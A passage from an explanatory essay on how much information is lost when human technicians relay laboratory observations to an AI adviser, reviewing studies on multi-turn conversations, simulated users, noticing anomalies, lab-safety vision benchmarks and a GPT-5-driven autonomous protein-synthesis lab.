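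Some of the inbound loss in the medical trial may have the same cause. A participant might report a symptom in her third message, but by then the model may already be basing its answers on a diagnosis. Similarly, a laboratory technician might type "it failed" at nine o'clock, mention the ten-minute wait at ten and send the photograph after lunch. The AI would then have a fairly complete record but could still give worse advice than if she had sent everything together.

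Repeating the facts helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 when it got one fragment at a time. Restating everything at the end raised the score to 77, and restating the earlier facts at every turn raised it to 65. GPT-4o scored 91 when it got the bulleted list with no earlier conversation to mislead it. This suggests that a technician should gather her scattered messages into one report and start a new conversation with it. OpenAI's cloning project did something similar when it put each round's results into a standard prompt.

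These models are old too, and newer ones may wait longer before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the same method on questions that require the model to look up documents. The assistants asked for clarification in 40.7 percent of their turns and attempted an answer in 44.2 percent, often before the user had finished explaining.

### Real users are harder than simulated ones

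Most recent measurements use a language model to play the person, because people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues tested this substitute by running 300 conversations with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, compared with less than 34.5 percent for real participants. How well the simulated patients identified conditions in a scenario was also unrelated to how well people did, so the simulation did not show which scenarios would be difficult.

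In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues found similar problems outside medicine. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators tended to give complete information at the start and were more cooperative and less uncertain than people. As a result, AI agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

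*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also finds that simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones. The simulated users ask more questions and are more polite.

Simulations therefore probably understate how much is lost when a real person relays information. Laban and colleagues say this of their own results, because their simulated user always ends up supplying every fact. But their test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the simulated user revealed the problem one sentence at a time, which few people would do. A technician who writes a full paragraph avoids part of the loss they measured.

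### Software, where the AI can check for itself

In programming, unlike laboratory work, the raw record is easy to send, since a coding agent can usually read and run the code itself. A person's report matters mainly for what isn't in the code, such as how the program should behave.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents perform when a report lacks detail. They had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. AI agents then tried to fix each problem with the full report, with the vague one, or with the vague one and the chance to question a simulated user who had read the full report. The simulated user answered only from that report and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

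All six models did worse with the vague report, and all recovered some of the loss by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-report performance after asking about four questions per problem. Two older Claude models reached up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 54 percent. Asking questions raised one model's success rate by 74 percent over its rate with the vague report alone.

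The models did this well only because the instructions forced them to ask. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and mixed full reports with vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the vague reports when the prompt merely said it could ask if anything was unclear. When the prompt said that asking was critical to success, it missed 18 percent and asked unnecessarily about only 3 percent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at programming, never asked under any prompt. For a laboratory, the easiest improvement may be a standing instruction for the AI to ask about vague reports before it recommends anything.

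The AI's choice of questions also matters. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user couldn't have known. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory could read the instrument's files first and question the technician only about what they don't show.

Access to the code also reduced the harm from the vague reports. When Claude Sonnet 4 could not ask questions, it searched the code at length and tried several solutions. Good programming models may also have reproduced the error themselves. An AI in a laboratory relay can do neither, since it would have to ask the technician to repeat the experiment.

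*Ambig-SWE* may overstate the loss because its artificially vague reports tend to contain less code, fewer error messages and fewer instructions for reproducing the problem than real vague reports do. However, some models may have seen these public problems during training, which would make missing information seem less harmful than it is.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies omissions more precisely. It sorts the information in the same 500 reports into categories, then removes chosen categories to produce 1,500 incomplete versions, so that the damage from different kinds of omission can be compared. A laboratory could do something similar with its old notebooks by deleting the handling notes from some entries and the raw counts from others, then checking which deletions change the AI's next recommendation.

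### Fixing a phone through its owner

A test with simulated phone-support customers is closer to the human relay, because the customer has to act as well as report. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes 114 technical-support problems, such as a phone with no mobile data because it is in airplane mode. In one condition, the AI controlled everything, including the phone. In the other, it had to guide a simulated customer, who checked the status bar, changed the settings and described the result.

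The AI's success rate fell by around 20 percent when it had to work through the customer. The problems and models were the same in both conditions, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of how much is lost in the relay. When guiding the customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the problems on a single attempt, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent.

The figure combines losses in both directions. The AI may give a confusing instruction, the customer may carry it out wrongly, or the customer's description of the result may be incomplete. Some of the drop may also be an artefact of the simulation, since the simulated customer made errors in 16 percent of conversations, and 6 percent had errors that Barres and colleagues class as critical.

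In other ways, the test made relaying easy. A phone's status bar displays exactly what the AI needs to know, in words or symbols that anyone can repeat. The simulated customer read it through software that returned plain text, so it couldn't overlook an icon. If the relay loses this much with a phone, it could lose more with a plate of bacteria, where the person has to judge what she sees. But technical support involves many steps in a row, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. A laboratory that asks the AI for advice once a day has fewer chances to make a mistake.

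### Repairing a bicycle with a distant expert

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had people repair bicycles while somebody else told them what to do, to find out how much an adviser gains from seeing the work. Much like an AI that can only make recommendations, the human adviser knew the task but couldn't touch the bicycle.

In the earlier experiment, reported in *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (1996), Kraut, Miller and Siegel asked 60 students to replace a bicycle seat, adjust the front brakes and fit a front derailleur, the part that moves the chain between gears. Each student had a manual on a small display in front of one eye. Some worked alone, and the rest could talk to an expert in another room. For some of these pairs, a camera on the student's hard hat also let the expert see roughly what the student was looking at.

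Students who worked alone took an average of 16.5 minutes per repair, compared with 7.5 minutes for those with an expert. They earned 51 percent of the available points for quality, which was judged on things like whether the seat was level, while students with an expert earned 79 percent. Sixty-two percent of the students working alone finished all three repairs, compared with 93 percent of those with help. So even a relay that loses information can be far better than having no adviser. But the camera made no measurable difference to speed, quality or the number of repairs completed.

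Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003), in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, report a further experiment, which added an adviser in the same room. Twenty-five people each did one repair with the adviser beside them, one with audio only, and one with audio and the head camera. The repairs took about 9 minutes side by side and 13 minutes at a distance, again with no significant difference between audio and video. The quality of the work was only slightly better side by side, and that difference could have been chance. (The times aren't comparable with the earlier experiment, in which all the advisers were experts. Most of the advisers here were novices with a little training.)

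The information missing at a distance mostly made repairs slower rather than worse. Pairs needed 123 utterances per repair with audio and 138 with video, but only 80 side by side. This fits von Hippel's definition of stickiness as the cost of transferring information. The adviser could keep asking until the description was good enough, and the pairs could catch many misunderstandings because a part in the wrong place wouldn't fit. Participants in the medical trial could also talk for as long as they liked, but nothing showed them that they had left out a symptom.

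### Why the head camera helped so little

The camera did change how people worked together. In the earlier experiment, students described what they were doing 40 times on average when their expert could see the work, and 55 times when the expert could not. The researchers looked closely at one step, attaching a small plate to the brake cable, and found that experts with video offered about twice as much help without being asked. In one case, an expert noticed that a student had started to unscrew the wrong part of the brake and told him about the quick-release lever.

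Pairs without video got the same information across by talking more. One student described the plate as a little horseshoe "thingy", and the expert used her word for it from then on. Speech substituted well enough for video in a familiar repair with a limited number of parts.

The video had drawbacks that cancelled out some of its benefits. The camera showed less than the student could see and didn't always point at what he was looking at. Its picture was too coarse for close-up work and lagged when he moved. Pairs had to keep checking what the adviser could see, and students had to move their heads to bring a part into view. When they worked side by side, the adviser could point and say "this one", but over video he had to describe the part in words even when both of them could see it.

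Modern headsets that share the executor's view with an AI remove some of these obstacles, but the wearer still decides where to look. Kraut and colleagues recommended a wider view that includes the surroundings. A fixed camera over the bench could add that view.

Seeing the problem directly seems to have mattered much more in Tyre and von Hippel's factories, where engineers could understand only 2 of 27 faults from descriptions alone. One likely reason is that the bicycle expert already knew what could go wrong and which questions to ask, while the engineers were looking for faults nobody had foreseen. An AI may therefore lose little by relying on a talkative executor when it helps with a standard procedure, but a great deal when it has to explain a strange result.

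### Laboratory novices with an AI adviser

The bicycle experts also didn't have to wait for a question, whereas a chatbot usually does. They were told to offer help when they noticed a mistake and to check on anyone who had been silent for a minute. A novice who doesn't realise something has gone wrong has no reason to message an AI.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of AI help for 153 laboratory novices. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI help and 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five, so chance could easily account for the difference. With so few people finishing, the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit or harm on this measure.

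The trial also doesn't separate relay loss from other causes of failure. A novice with an AI might fail because she described a problem badly, got poor advice, couldn't carry out good advice, or didn't ask for help at all. To separate these causes, the trial would have needed another group whose AI got the same questions plus a complete record of the work, such as video from the bench or notes from a trained observer. If that group had done much better, poor reports would be a likely cause of the failures, but if it had done no better, the cause would more likely be the AI's advice or the novices' skill at carrying it out.

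## Whether human executors notice and report anomalies

One reason to keep a person at the bench is that she may spot something nobody asked about. Suppose an AI asks a technician to count colonies, and one of them is a strange colour. This anomaly reaches the AI only if she notices the colour, recognises that it might matter, and mentions it in her report. If each step worked 80 percent of the time (a made-up figure), about 51 percent of anomalies would reach the AI. A better reporting form helps only with the last step, so even a perfect form would raise this to 64 percent.

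### Scruff on the chart

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell was a PhD student at Cambridge, where her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed a radio telescope to find quasars. These are compact, very distant sources whose radio signal flickers as it passes through the solar wind. Bell's position was a little like an executor's, since Hewish had chosen the question and the method, while she operated the telescope and analysed its output by hand. Bell Burnell (1979) recalls in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* that the pen recorders produced 96 feet of chart paper a day.

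Six or eight weeks into the survey, Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed occasional "scruff" that didn't look quite like a flickering source or interference. According to Cambridge University Library's *Susan Jocelyn Bell Burnell (b. 1943)*, the mark was about 10 millimetres wide, or roughly one part in 3,000 of a day's chart paper. She realised she had seen it before on charts of the same patch of sky.

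Finding out whether the scruff mattered took much longer. She and Hewish decided to record it with the paper running faster, which would spread the signal out. She went to the observatory every day for weeks and recorded only receiver noise. Then she skipped a day to go to a lecture, and the scruff turned up on that day's ordinary chart. At the end of November she caught it on a fast recording, as a series of pulses one and a third seconds apart.

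When Bell Burnell told Hewish about the pulses, his first reaction was that they must be man-made. She calls this very sensible, and says that only "a truly remarkable depth of ignorance" kept her from seeing why they couldn't come from a star. Hewish came to watch the next day, and the pulses appeared again. He then checked the old charts and found that the source kept pace with the stars, appearing about four minutes earlier each day, which ruled out almost anything on Earth except other astronomers. A second telescope also detected the pulses. Their source was the first known pulsar, which astronomers now understand to be a spinning neutron star.

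Just before Christmas, Bell saw scruff on a chart of a different part of the sky. She found it on earlier charts of that part too, so she had either missed it or not yet analysed them. Hewish kept the survey running over the holiday, changing the paper and filling the inkwells, but he left the charts on her desk unanalysed. When she came back, she found two more sources on a single piece of chart.

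Reporting was the easy part for Bell because she could talk to Hewish in person, and he was interested enough to come and see for himself. They could also go back to the charts, which would have been impossible if she had kept only a list of quasars.

Bell's story shows that a person can carry an anomaly through all three steps, but not how often people do. She is famous because she succeeded at every step. Someone who throws away a similar chart leaves no record of the anomaly and may never learn that they missed it, so ten celebrated discoveries could come from twelve anomalies or from twelve thousand. To estimate a rate, researchers need to count anomalies whether or not they led to a discovery, or plant one and see who finds it.

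### What biologists do with unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on and recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories, and interviewed the scientists. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analysed 12 of these meetings at three laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results (53 percent) did not fit their predictions.

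They followed up 154 of the 223, and in 84 cases the unexpected result came back. Their explanations changed when it did:

| | Blamed the method | Offered a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the result first appeared (223 results) | 88% | 12% |
| After it recurred (84 results) | 39% | 61% |

The scientists had good reason to blame the method nearly nine times in ten, since they knew from experience that mistakes such as a wrong incubation temperature are common. They were often right, as 70 of the 154 results they followed up did not recur. They changed their minds when they saw the same odd result again.

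The laboratories never followed up the other 69 anomalies. If these would have recurred as often as the ones they did follow up, the laboratories dropped about 38 repeatable anomalies. That estimate is probably too high, because scientists presumably pursue the most promising results first. Still, these were experts discussing their own projects with colleagues. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that laboratories have developed "fairly sophisticated structures" for dealing with the unexpected, and a technician who types her results to an AI may have no such structures.

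Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar effect of repetition in an experiment with 32 participants. The participants judged from a series of cases whether a red pill made people happy. They gave less weight to strong evidence that it did when they had read that the pill had no plausible way of affecting mood. This discounting was clear after 10, 20 and 30 cases but no longer statistically significant after 40.

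When an AI changes the protocol every round, a technician has few chances to see the same anomaly twice. She sees it once, assumes she made a mistake and moves on. If five technicians in five laboratories each see it once, only the AI can connect the five observations, and only if they all mention what they took to be their own mistakes.

The meeting data include only results that somebody had already noticed and brought to the meeting, so they provide a lot of evidence about how scientists judge unexpected results but almost none about how many they overlook.

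For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed scientists as they looked at their own data. Two astronomers studying a galaxy remarked on 9 anomalies in 53 minutes, and a physicist checking a computer model remarked on 4 in 15 minutes. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers came back to an anomaly over four times as often as to an expected feature, and the physicist over three times as often.

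This evidence comes from three people, all with doctorates and years of experience, and nobody counted what they missed. They were also talking the whole time, the astronomers to each other and the physicist aloud for the recording. At their rate, a person would notice at least ten odd things in an hour of looking. A technician who saw that many would not type them all up, so she would have to decide which ones the AI needed.

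### Missing a gorilla

When researchers plant an anomaly, they know how many people could have noticed it, so they can calculate the share who did. The other methods lack that denominator. In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers watched a film of people passing a basketball and counted one team's passes. About half the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the players halfway through the film and beat their chest.

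Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, wondered whether scientists analysing data might do the same. They invented a dataset that gave the body mass index of 1,786 men and women and the number of steps each took on one day. Plotting one against the other revealed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was only asked what they concluded from the data.

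Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without. Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure compares odds. 64 percent of them found it, compared with 26 percent of the students with hypotheses, which makes them about two and a half times as likely to find it.

The result is also shaky because it comes from only 33 students. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the counts and found the data about six times more likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference. The ratio was only three when the analysis allowed for an effect in either direction. They think the claim is plausible but call the evidence modest.

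Other critics objected that the hypotheses were a trick to distract the students. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that distraction was what they wanted to test, and that the gorilla was only a way to tell whether a student had plotted the data. This makes the experiment more relevant to a laboratory. Many of the students with hypotheses missed the gorilla because they never made the plot, rather than because they overlooked it there. They could answer the questions without plotting the data. Similarly, a technician told only to count colonies has no need to turn the plate over or look at the tube it came from.

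In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

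A radiologist who overlooks a gorilla in a lung scan does the patient no harm, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes other radiology studies in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. Experts can miss an unexpected object even when it is large.

Experience doesn't help much either. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts missed an unexpected object. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the object's relevance to the experts' field made no notable difference. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. They interpret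 this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to ignore what doesn't bear on the match. But when an experiment goes wrong, the same habit could lead an expert to miss the cause.

### Does it help to have no hypothesis?

A person who follows an AI's instructions often has no hypothesis of her own. She may therefore look at the results more openly than the scientist who designed the experiment, but she may also miss anomalies because she doesn't know what results were expected.

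The best evidence for the first prediction comes from Yanai and Lercher's students. Bell's case also supports it, at least for recognising what matters, because she took seriously a possibility that her better-informed supervisor had dismissed.

However, a narrow task can make people miss anomalies even when they have no hypothesis. The people counting basketball passes had no hypothesis, and half of them still missed the gorilla. The students who did well in Yanai and Lercher's experiment had an open question, with neither a hypothesis nor a narrow task. An AI's instructions usually name the quantities to measure, which puts the executor closer to the students who did badly, even if nobody tells her the hypothesis.

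The second prediction is nearly true by definition, because an anomaly is an observation that doesn't fit what somebody expected. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning that starts from such a mismatch. *Advancing science by designing for surprise* describes it as a collision between an expectation and a surprising anomaly, which leads someone to propose a new rule. Dunbar could count 223 of 417 results as unexpected only because the scientists had made predictions.

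Knowing what to expect matters most when the anomaly is something missing. One scientist filmed by Trickett and colleagues said, "I should be seeing another peak somewhere in here". Someone who didn't expect a peak there would not notice its absence, even if they looked with an open mind.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of expectation. Yanai and Lercher think that the hypothesis a scientist sets out to test can get in the way of discovery, but that her background knowledge of what is normal is essential to it. In one of their examples, physiologists recorded an electrical current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way, and their laboratory called it the "funny" current. They could tell it was strange because they already knew what normal heart currents look like, although they had not set out to test that.

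Bell had this kind of background too. She needed the first few hundred feet of chart to learn what flickering sources and interference looked like, and the scruff stood out because it looked like neither. She also knew the purpose of the survey well enough to find it odd that the source was overhead at night, when the flicker should be weakest.

An experienced technician running an AI's experiment knows a lot, but mostly about materials and equipment. She will probably notice that a culture smells wrong or that a gel has set badly. She is less likely to notice a result that is strange only in light of the AI's theory. Sixty healthy colonies look to her like a successful plate, even if the theory implies that the plate should be bare. The AI can catch that anomaly itself as long as she sends the count. The anomalies most likely to be missed are those that she has to observe in person but would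 need the AI's theory to recognise, like the loose screws in Tyre and von Hippel's factory.

None of these experiments tested people who were carrying out an AI's plan. The students analysed invented data at a computer, the radiologists were doing a version of their ordinary job, and Dunbar's biologists were testing their own ideas. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer case with the roles reversed, in which AI agents ran an X-ray instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours under high-level guidance from one scientist. In the transcripts, between 59 and 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, counting both the human and the agents. This suggests that a second participant often helps to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often a technician would catch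 an AI's mistakes.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give technicians an AI-written protocol and plant an anomaly in the materials, such as a few colonies of the wrong colour. Some technicians would receive only the steps, some the steps and the purpose, and some the expected result as well. The researchers would then compare the written reports with what the technicians said when asked directly about the colonies. This would help distinguish technicians who noticed the colour but didn't report it from those who never noticed it.

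### Why an anomaly may go unreported

Even if the technician notices the strange colony and suspects that it matters, the form she fills in may have nowhere to record it. If the form only has fields for a protocol number, a colony count and success or failure, she has to make an extra effort to mention the colour.

Industries that take rare events seriously include space for prose in their reports. When an American nuclear plant has a shutdown or another event that could affect safety, it must file a report with the regulator. *LERCause*, a paper on analysing these reports by computer, describes a form with checkboxes and free-text fields for a summary and a detailed narrative, which may cover the investigation, the causes and similar past events. A laboratory could copy this form, but the nuclear version is only filed after a qualifying event. An odd reading that came to nothing would presumably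 not qualify, and many laboratory anomalies look like that at first.

The gorilla dataset gives some reason to doubt that adding a box marked "anything else?" will do much, though it takes almost no effort. Yanai and Lercher asked the students with hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else, and 14 of the 19 still missed the gorilla. A final open question lets people record what they have seen, but it comes after they have decided how hard to look.

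Lack of time is another obstacle. While Bell was chasing the first pulsar, she fell behind on the routine chart analysis that her PhD was supposed to be about. A technician whose manager counts completed runs faces the same choice every day, with less to gain, because if she spends ten minutes describing an oddity that turns out to be important, someone else will probably get the credit.

A junior technician may also fear being blamed for an anomaly. Hou and colleagues note that junior staff such as graduate students and technicians often do much of the hands-on work, while senior scientists spend more of their time on grants, papers and talks. Dunbar found that scientists first blamed the method for 88 percent of unexpected results, and at the bench, blaming the method often means blaming whoever carried it out. If the technician reports an anomaly, her boss will therefore probably take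 it, at first, as evidence that she made a mistake. She might find it easier to admit a mistake to an AI, which won't get angry with her, but not if her boss reads the transcript.

Dunbar's biologists at least discussed these results openly. None of the studies described here measured how many anomalies people keep to themselves out of fear or lack of time, so any estimate of this loss would be a guess.

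Trust in the AI's plan could make the problem worse. If the person running the experiment thinks the AI is usually right, a result that contradicts the plan looks like her own error, and she will naturally run the experiment again. Suppose a flawed protocol works one time in five. If she repeats every failure once and reports only the last attempt, her reports will show the protocol working 36 percent of the time, or 49 percent if she allows up to two repeats. Each report is true, but it omits the earlier runs, which she may regard as practice.

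Expected results get less scrutiny than unexpected ones. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, they typically led straight to the next experiment. A technician who trusts the AI will similarly accept a lucky success at once and question a genuine failure. If she thinks the AI's ideas are mostly nonsense, she won't find a failure worth describing. As with silent repairs to a protocol, the AI can't correct for either habit if it doesn't know about it. Asking her to report every attempt, including the ones she thinks she spoiled, would help the AI account for repeated runs.

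### Telling the executor what to expect

The simplest way to give the technician an expectation is to tell her what the AI predicts. A note such as "This plate should have about 200 colonies, and the control should have none" takes a few seconds to read. If she then finds eleven colonies, or a control covered in growth, she knows at once that something is wrong. She can save the plate and check the tube before anybody throws it away. Without the prediction, she might send the numbers and throw out the materials.

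The prediction also tells her what she is supposed to find, which can affect what she sees. In the red pill experiment, Fugelsang and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill had caused happiness. The ratings averaged 3.31 when participants had read about a plausible mechanism and 2.52 when the mechanism was implausible, although the evidence was equally strong. People can reasonably use background theory to judge a cause. But if the AI's theory influences the report, the report is less independent as evidence, which is a particular problem if the AI then counts it as support for the theory.

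How much this matters depends on the measurement. A machine that prints a temperature will print the same one whatever prediction she has read. But if she has to decide whether a faint speck is a colony, a prediction of 200 may well push her count upwards. A prediction may also sway her judgement of whether a culture looks healthy.

The AI can get much of the benefit without this risk, because it needn't share every prediction. It can compare the count with its forecast itself, but it can't check anything she doesn't report, such as how the mixture looked along the way. It is therefore more useful to tell her what each stage normally looks like and what would be a reason to stop. For example, the AI could tell her that the mixture should stay clear and ask her to photograph it if it turns cloudy. This gives her some of the background that let Bell recognise the scruff. It also directs her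 attention to the mixture, which a request for a colony count does not, although it may draw her attention away from something else.

The AI should also time its prediction carefully. It could ask her an open question about what she sees, then ask for the count, and share its prediction only after she has submitted both answers. She could then look again while the plate is still on the bench and add a second note if anything now seems odd. This way, the prediction can help her spot anomalies without influencing her first note. This won't work for a reaction that is over in a minute, because she needs to know beforehand what would be strange. If the result of such a reaction depends on her judgement, a colleague who hasn't seen the prediction could do the count.

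## Whether an AI given the raw record would see more

If the technician uploads the photograph of the plate, the instrument files and a video of the bench, the AI can look for anomalies itself instead of depending on her to notice them. It can still fail to act on the odd clump at the bottom of the tube in three ways. The camera may have pointed at the plate, so that no file shows the clump. The photograph may show the clump, but the AI may mistake it for a reflection in the plastic. Or the AI may recognise the clump, list it among twenty other things in the picture, and recommend the next experiment as if it didn't matter.

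A laboratory can often tell which of these happened. If a person who knows about the clump can't find it in the photograph either, the laboratory needs a better camera or a different angle. If she can find it, she can ask the AI what is at the bottom of the tube. A wrong answer means the AI misread the image, so a model with better vision would help. A right answer means it perceived the clump but didn't treat it as important, so it may need to know more about the experiment and what a normal tube looks like. She should also ask about a few clean tubes, in case the model reports a clump whenever somebody asks about one.

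### Hazards on a workbench

The closest tests use pictures of laboratory hazards. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on images of 164 laboratory tasks, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Multiple-choice questions asked what was in the scene (perception), what could go wrong (reasoning) and what to do next (planning).

| Share of questions answered correctly | Perception | Reasoning | Planning |
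|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 89% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 65% | 89% | 79% |

All three models came closest to people in reasoning and fell furthest behind in perception, where GPT-5.2 trailed by 19 points. They seem to have had a good deal of knowledge about laboratory safety but more trouble identifying what the camera showed. The difference between reasoning and perception may be partly an artefact, because a question about what could go wrong may reveal some of what is in the picture.

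Multiple-choice questions also direct the model's attention, but nobody directs it to an unexpected anomaly. In a second test, the models had to identify the unsafe things in each scene themselves. GPT-5.2 found 70 percent of those that human annotators had marked, and people found 85 percent. But only 42 percent of the things GPT-5.2 named were on the annotators' list, compared with 90 percent for people. The older GPT-4o found 33 percent, and 34 percent of what it named was on the list.

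Sun and colleagues also asked how dangerous each scene was. When the risk was moderate or high, GPT-5.2 underrated it about a third of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 23 percent of the time, compared with under 6 percent for people. Some of these mistakes presumably began with a hazard the model hadn't recognised, so the figures include failures to perceive a hazard as well as failures to treat one as important.

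The models in the table date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But hazards are easier to spot than most anomalies because safety rules list them, while no rule covers an anomaly such as sixty healthy colonies on a plate that should be bare.

Performance also varies with the kind of laboratory. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that scenes involving cryogenic liquids and physics were harder than others in a test of seven models. LLaVA, an open model, scored zero when it had only the image. A laboratory that plans to rely on a model should therefore try it on its own photographs first. If the results are poor, the laboratory could train a model on its own recordings, as the LabOS team did.

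### Keeping the microscope in focus

What a sensor captures often depends on who operates it. If nobody focuses the microscope, the raw record is blurred. In *LabOSBench*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could run instruments. They built browser simulations of eight instruments, including electron microscopes and an X-ray diffraction machine, and divided the work into 96 subtasks, such as loading a sample or adjusting the focus. The agents received screenshots and operated the simulations by clicking, dragging and typing.

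People completed 92 percent of the subtasks on average. GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, completed 73 percent by itself and 81 percent with GTA1, a framework for controlling software through its screen. But Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 62 percent to 46 percent with a different framework.

The averages combine very different results from different instruments. GPT-5.5 completed every subtask on an instrument that identifies the elements in a sample, where the steps follow a fairly fixed order. On the light microscope, it completed only half, while people completed 92 percent. Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to adjustments that depend on feedback, where the operator has to change a setting, look at the image and decide what to change next. These adjustments also determine whether an anomaly will be visible in the image, so an AI that operates the microscope badly can lose information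 before it starts interpreting the image.

Each subtask in these tests began with the simulator in the correct state, whereas in a real session an early mistake carries over. If an agent completes 81 percent of steps and failures are independent, it will get through a twelve-step procedure without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. The same calculation gives people less than 40 percent, which is surely too low because they can go back and redo a step. Still, Zou and colleagues find that agents struggle with whole workflows. For now, a laboratory might get more from the AI if the technician focuses the microscope and the AI receives the image.

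### From the plate reader to GPT-5

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks built an experimental loop in which GPT-5 received no written reports from an executor. The goal was to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, and robots dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the protein glowed. Software then returned the results to GPT-5. After six rounds over six months, the protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

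At first, GPT-5 received little more than it did in OpenAI's cloning project with Red Queen Bio. For three rounds, it received only the amount of protein in each reaction. From the fourth round, it also got the raw fluorescence readings, the results of the controls, the batch numbers of the reagents, a list of liquid-handling errors and the actual incubation times. (The plan was 20 hours, but plates sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.) The data might now explain an unexpectedly low yield.

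Both cost and yield improved sharply in that round, but it is impossible to tell how much the extra data contributed because several other things had changed too. GPT-5 also gained access to the internet, a computer, data-analysis software and a new paper containing the best published recipe, and Ginkgo's staff had meanwhile improved the DNA and the cell extract. A cleaner test would have given two copies of GPT-5 the same tools and paper, given only one of them the extra data, and compared the plates they designed.

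Earlier, in its notes on the first round, GPT-5 pointed out that yields from supposedly identical reactions on the same plate had a typical spread of more than 40 percent of the average. Ginkgo's staff then tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others so that less solid would form in them. The typical spread fell to 17 percent. GPT-5 had detected the problem from the yields alone, but they contained no information about solids in the stock solutions, so someone had to examine the solutions themselves.

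The staff also prepared and loaded the reagents and wrote the programs that controlled the robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight of reagent handling and protocol improvements among the project's limitations. The results also cover only one protein, and everyone who wrote the paper was a current or former employee of the two companies.

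Smith and colleagues report finding basic design flaws in only 2 of 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the volume of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, so no protein formed. Software had already rejected designs that the robots couldn't run, so the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed. The count includes only the flaws that people found, and a plate containing only sugars is much easier to recognise as a mistake than one with slightly too little of one salt.

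Smith and colleagues say they found both flaws after the plates had run. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what may be the first flaw. It reports that GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water to fit in more ingredients, and that Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the reactions anyway at a slightly larger volume. If so, people were quietly repairing instructions even in a laboratory run largely by robots.

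### Who caught the errors at the X-ray beamline

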